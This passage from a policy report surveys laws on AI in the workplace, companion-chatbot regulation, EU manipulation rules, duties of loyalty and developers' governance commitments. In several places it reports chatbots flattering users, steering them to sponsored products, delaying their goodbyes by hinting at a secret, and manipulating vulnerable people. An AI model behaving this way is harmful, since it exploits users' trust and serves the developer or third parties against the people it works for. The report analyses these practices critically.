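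It also matters who gets the new freedom. If a state lets nurses make diagnoses with AI, it creates better jobs for nurses but somewhat hurts doctors, whereas letting AI make diagnoses alone removes the need for either. Illinois, by contrast, banned AI from providing therapy on its own in 2025.

### Limits on automated managers

Licences and works councils protect people who have some bargaining power. Warehouse and delivery workers usually have less, so their protection depends more on rules that bind every employer.

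The EU has gone furthest. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. Its directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a person to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a delivery or ride-hailing worker. The worker can demand an explanation and a review. This comes close to what Pettit asks for, because it gives workers a way to contest the platform's decisions. The directive doesn't cover ordinary warehouses, and the AI Act's wider duties for AI that manages staff don't yet apply.

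California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad. A narrower California law, in force since 2022, requires warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and bans quotas that leave no time for breaks. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses, which Amazon disputed. The fine shows that the state enforces the law, but it doesn't show whether people now work at a safer pace.

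Rules that only require disclosure have a poor record. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit if software largely decides whom they hire. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover their software, so the study couldn't determine which ones were breaking it.

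New York State tried something similar for layoffs. Large employers must announce mass layoffs in advance, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if automation is a reason. No employer ticked it in the first few months. Perhaps few of them had replaced anyone with AI, but employers also gain nothing by admitting it. A company that only stops hiring, as most of those in Anthropic's interviews did, doesn't have to fill in the form. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report to the federal government the numbers of jobs eliminated, created and left unfilled because of AI. The number left unfilled would be the most useful and the hardest to check.

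### Companion chatbots

US states have moved faster on companion chatbots, after parents sued over their children's deaths. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that one law firm counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describe several that passed.

| Measure | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users that they are talking to software | In force since November 2025 |
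| California, SB 243 | The same kind of safeguards, plus reminders to children every three hours to take a break | In force since January 2026 |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | No AI may pose as a licensed mental health professional | In force since July 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Disclosure and safeguards for minors | Enacted in March 2026 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Disclosure and crisis referrals; users can sue for $1,000 per violation | Enacted; applies from January 2027 |
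| Nebraska, LB 525 | Safety and transparency duties for conversational AI | Enacted; applies from July 2027 |
| Federal People-First Chatbot Act | No ads based on chats; monthly checks for emotional dependence | Bill |
| California, AB 1064 | No companion for children that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or put validation above accuracy or safety | Vetoed in October 2025 |

The laws in force are too new for there to be good evidence of their effects. The disclosures may achieve little, since labels did little to protect people from flattery or sponsored recommendations in the experiments on chatbots, and someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year already knows that it is software. Crisis referrals have a more direct purpose, and companies can test whether their chatbots make these referrals.

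Measures that would have changed the product itself fared worse. An early version of SB 243 restricted rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed the restriction before the bill passed. AB 1064 addressed sycophancy almost explicitly, but Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a ban on teenagers using chatbots. His objection has some merit, since nearly every chatbot can foreseeably say something harmful to somebody.

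Private lawsuits give companies a stronger reason to comply, but also a reason to be cautious. PYMNTS reports that Oregon's law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If each message counts, a 40-message conversation could cost a company $40,000. IAPP adds that the new laws could cover a company merely because it uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty. Some companies may respond by having their chatbots refuse to discuss distress and give lonely users only a telephone number.

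The federal bill goes further and would forbid developers to use conversations to choose or tailor ads, which is how ChatGPT's ads work. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) promotes a similar measure for states, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) shows that some state bills would also ban using chats for advertising. OpenAI could still show ads unrelated to the conversation, but they would earn less, so free users might get a weaker model. Another clause would affect workers, perhaps unintentionally. If a company's chatbot answers customers, the company would have to transfer them to a person in the United States when they ask. The furniture shop could still buy Resolver, but it would have to keep its support desk.

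### EU rules on manipulation

The AI Act has banned manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It would probably cover a chatbot that pushed a vulnerable person into a ruinous loan, but probably not an AI companion that delays people's goodbyes by hinting at a secret, even though it does this to many people.

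The Digital Services Act may be better suited to small harms that affect many people. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI must now assess each year what risks its service poses to society. Whether these assessments cover sycophancy will depend largely on what the Commission asks for.

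### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want a broader rule. Lawyers and trustees owe their clients loyalty, so they can't use the client's trust to benefit themselves or others. Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data. If such a duty covered AI agents, they couldn't book a hotel that pays their owner a commission when the traveller asked for a different one. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, would create a duty of loyalty for online services, but Congress hasn't passed it.

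Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with the duty that directors of a company funded by advertising already owe its shareholders, who profit when users stay longer and reveal more. Legislators could put users first, but that would in effect forbid much of the company's business, and Khan and Pozen would rather they say so openly. The duty to users is also vague. A court can recognise a hidden commission, but it would struggle to decide whether a chatbot was disloyal when it told someone that they were right to leave their husband.

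A narrow duty avoids most of this by forbidding a company to act for a third party against the user. It would cover the chatbot that steered people to sponsored books, but not flattery, which serves only the developer and often pleases the user. A wider duty to act in people's best interests would cover flattery, but developers would have to decide what those interests are, and Sharma and colleagues count it as disempowerment when an AI replaces people's values with its own.

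A duty of loyalty to users raises a different problem at work, because the user isn't the one paying for the product. An AI support assistant loyal to an employee couldn't report that employee's mistakes to the manager who pays for the assistant.

### What would make developers' promises binding

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who accept lower profits, for instance by refusing to sell surveillance software, but it hardly obliges them to do so. Workers replaced by AI can't sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can, and only if together they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Shareholders can also vote to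 give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI dropped its equivalent status in Nevada in 2024, and the public learned of it only the following year.

Both developers have governance arrangements beyond their legal form. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and when OpenAI restructured in 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general can take the company to court, which makes those commitments firmer than a mission statement. The commitments mostly concern safety and the foundation's control, not whether products help or replace workers.

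A specific promise is easier to enforce than a general one. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, so OpenAI takes a legal risk if advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers after it has said they won't. Nobody could bring such a case over a promise to benefit humanity. Outside auditors are still needed to check whether OpenAI keeps its promise about advertisers.

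A developer could make an equally specific promise about work by writing into its contracts that customers may not use its AI to count employees' idle minutes, and by cutting off those who do. Some of those customers would then buy from a competitor that had made no such promise. A law that bound every developer would remove that competitor's advantage, so a developer that meant its promise would have good reason to lobby for such a law.
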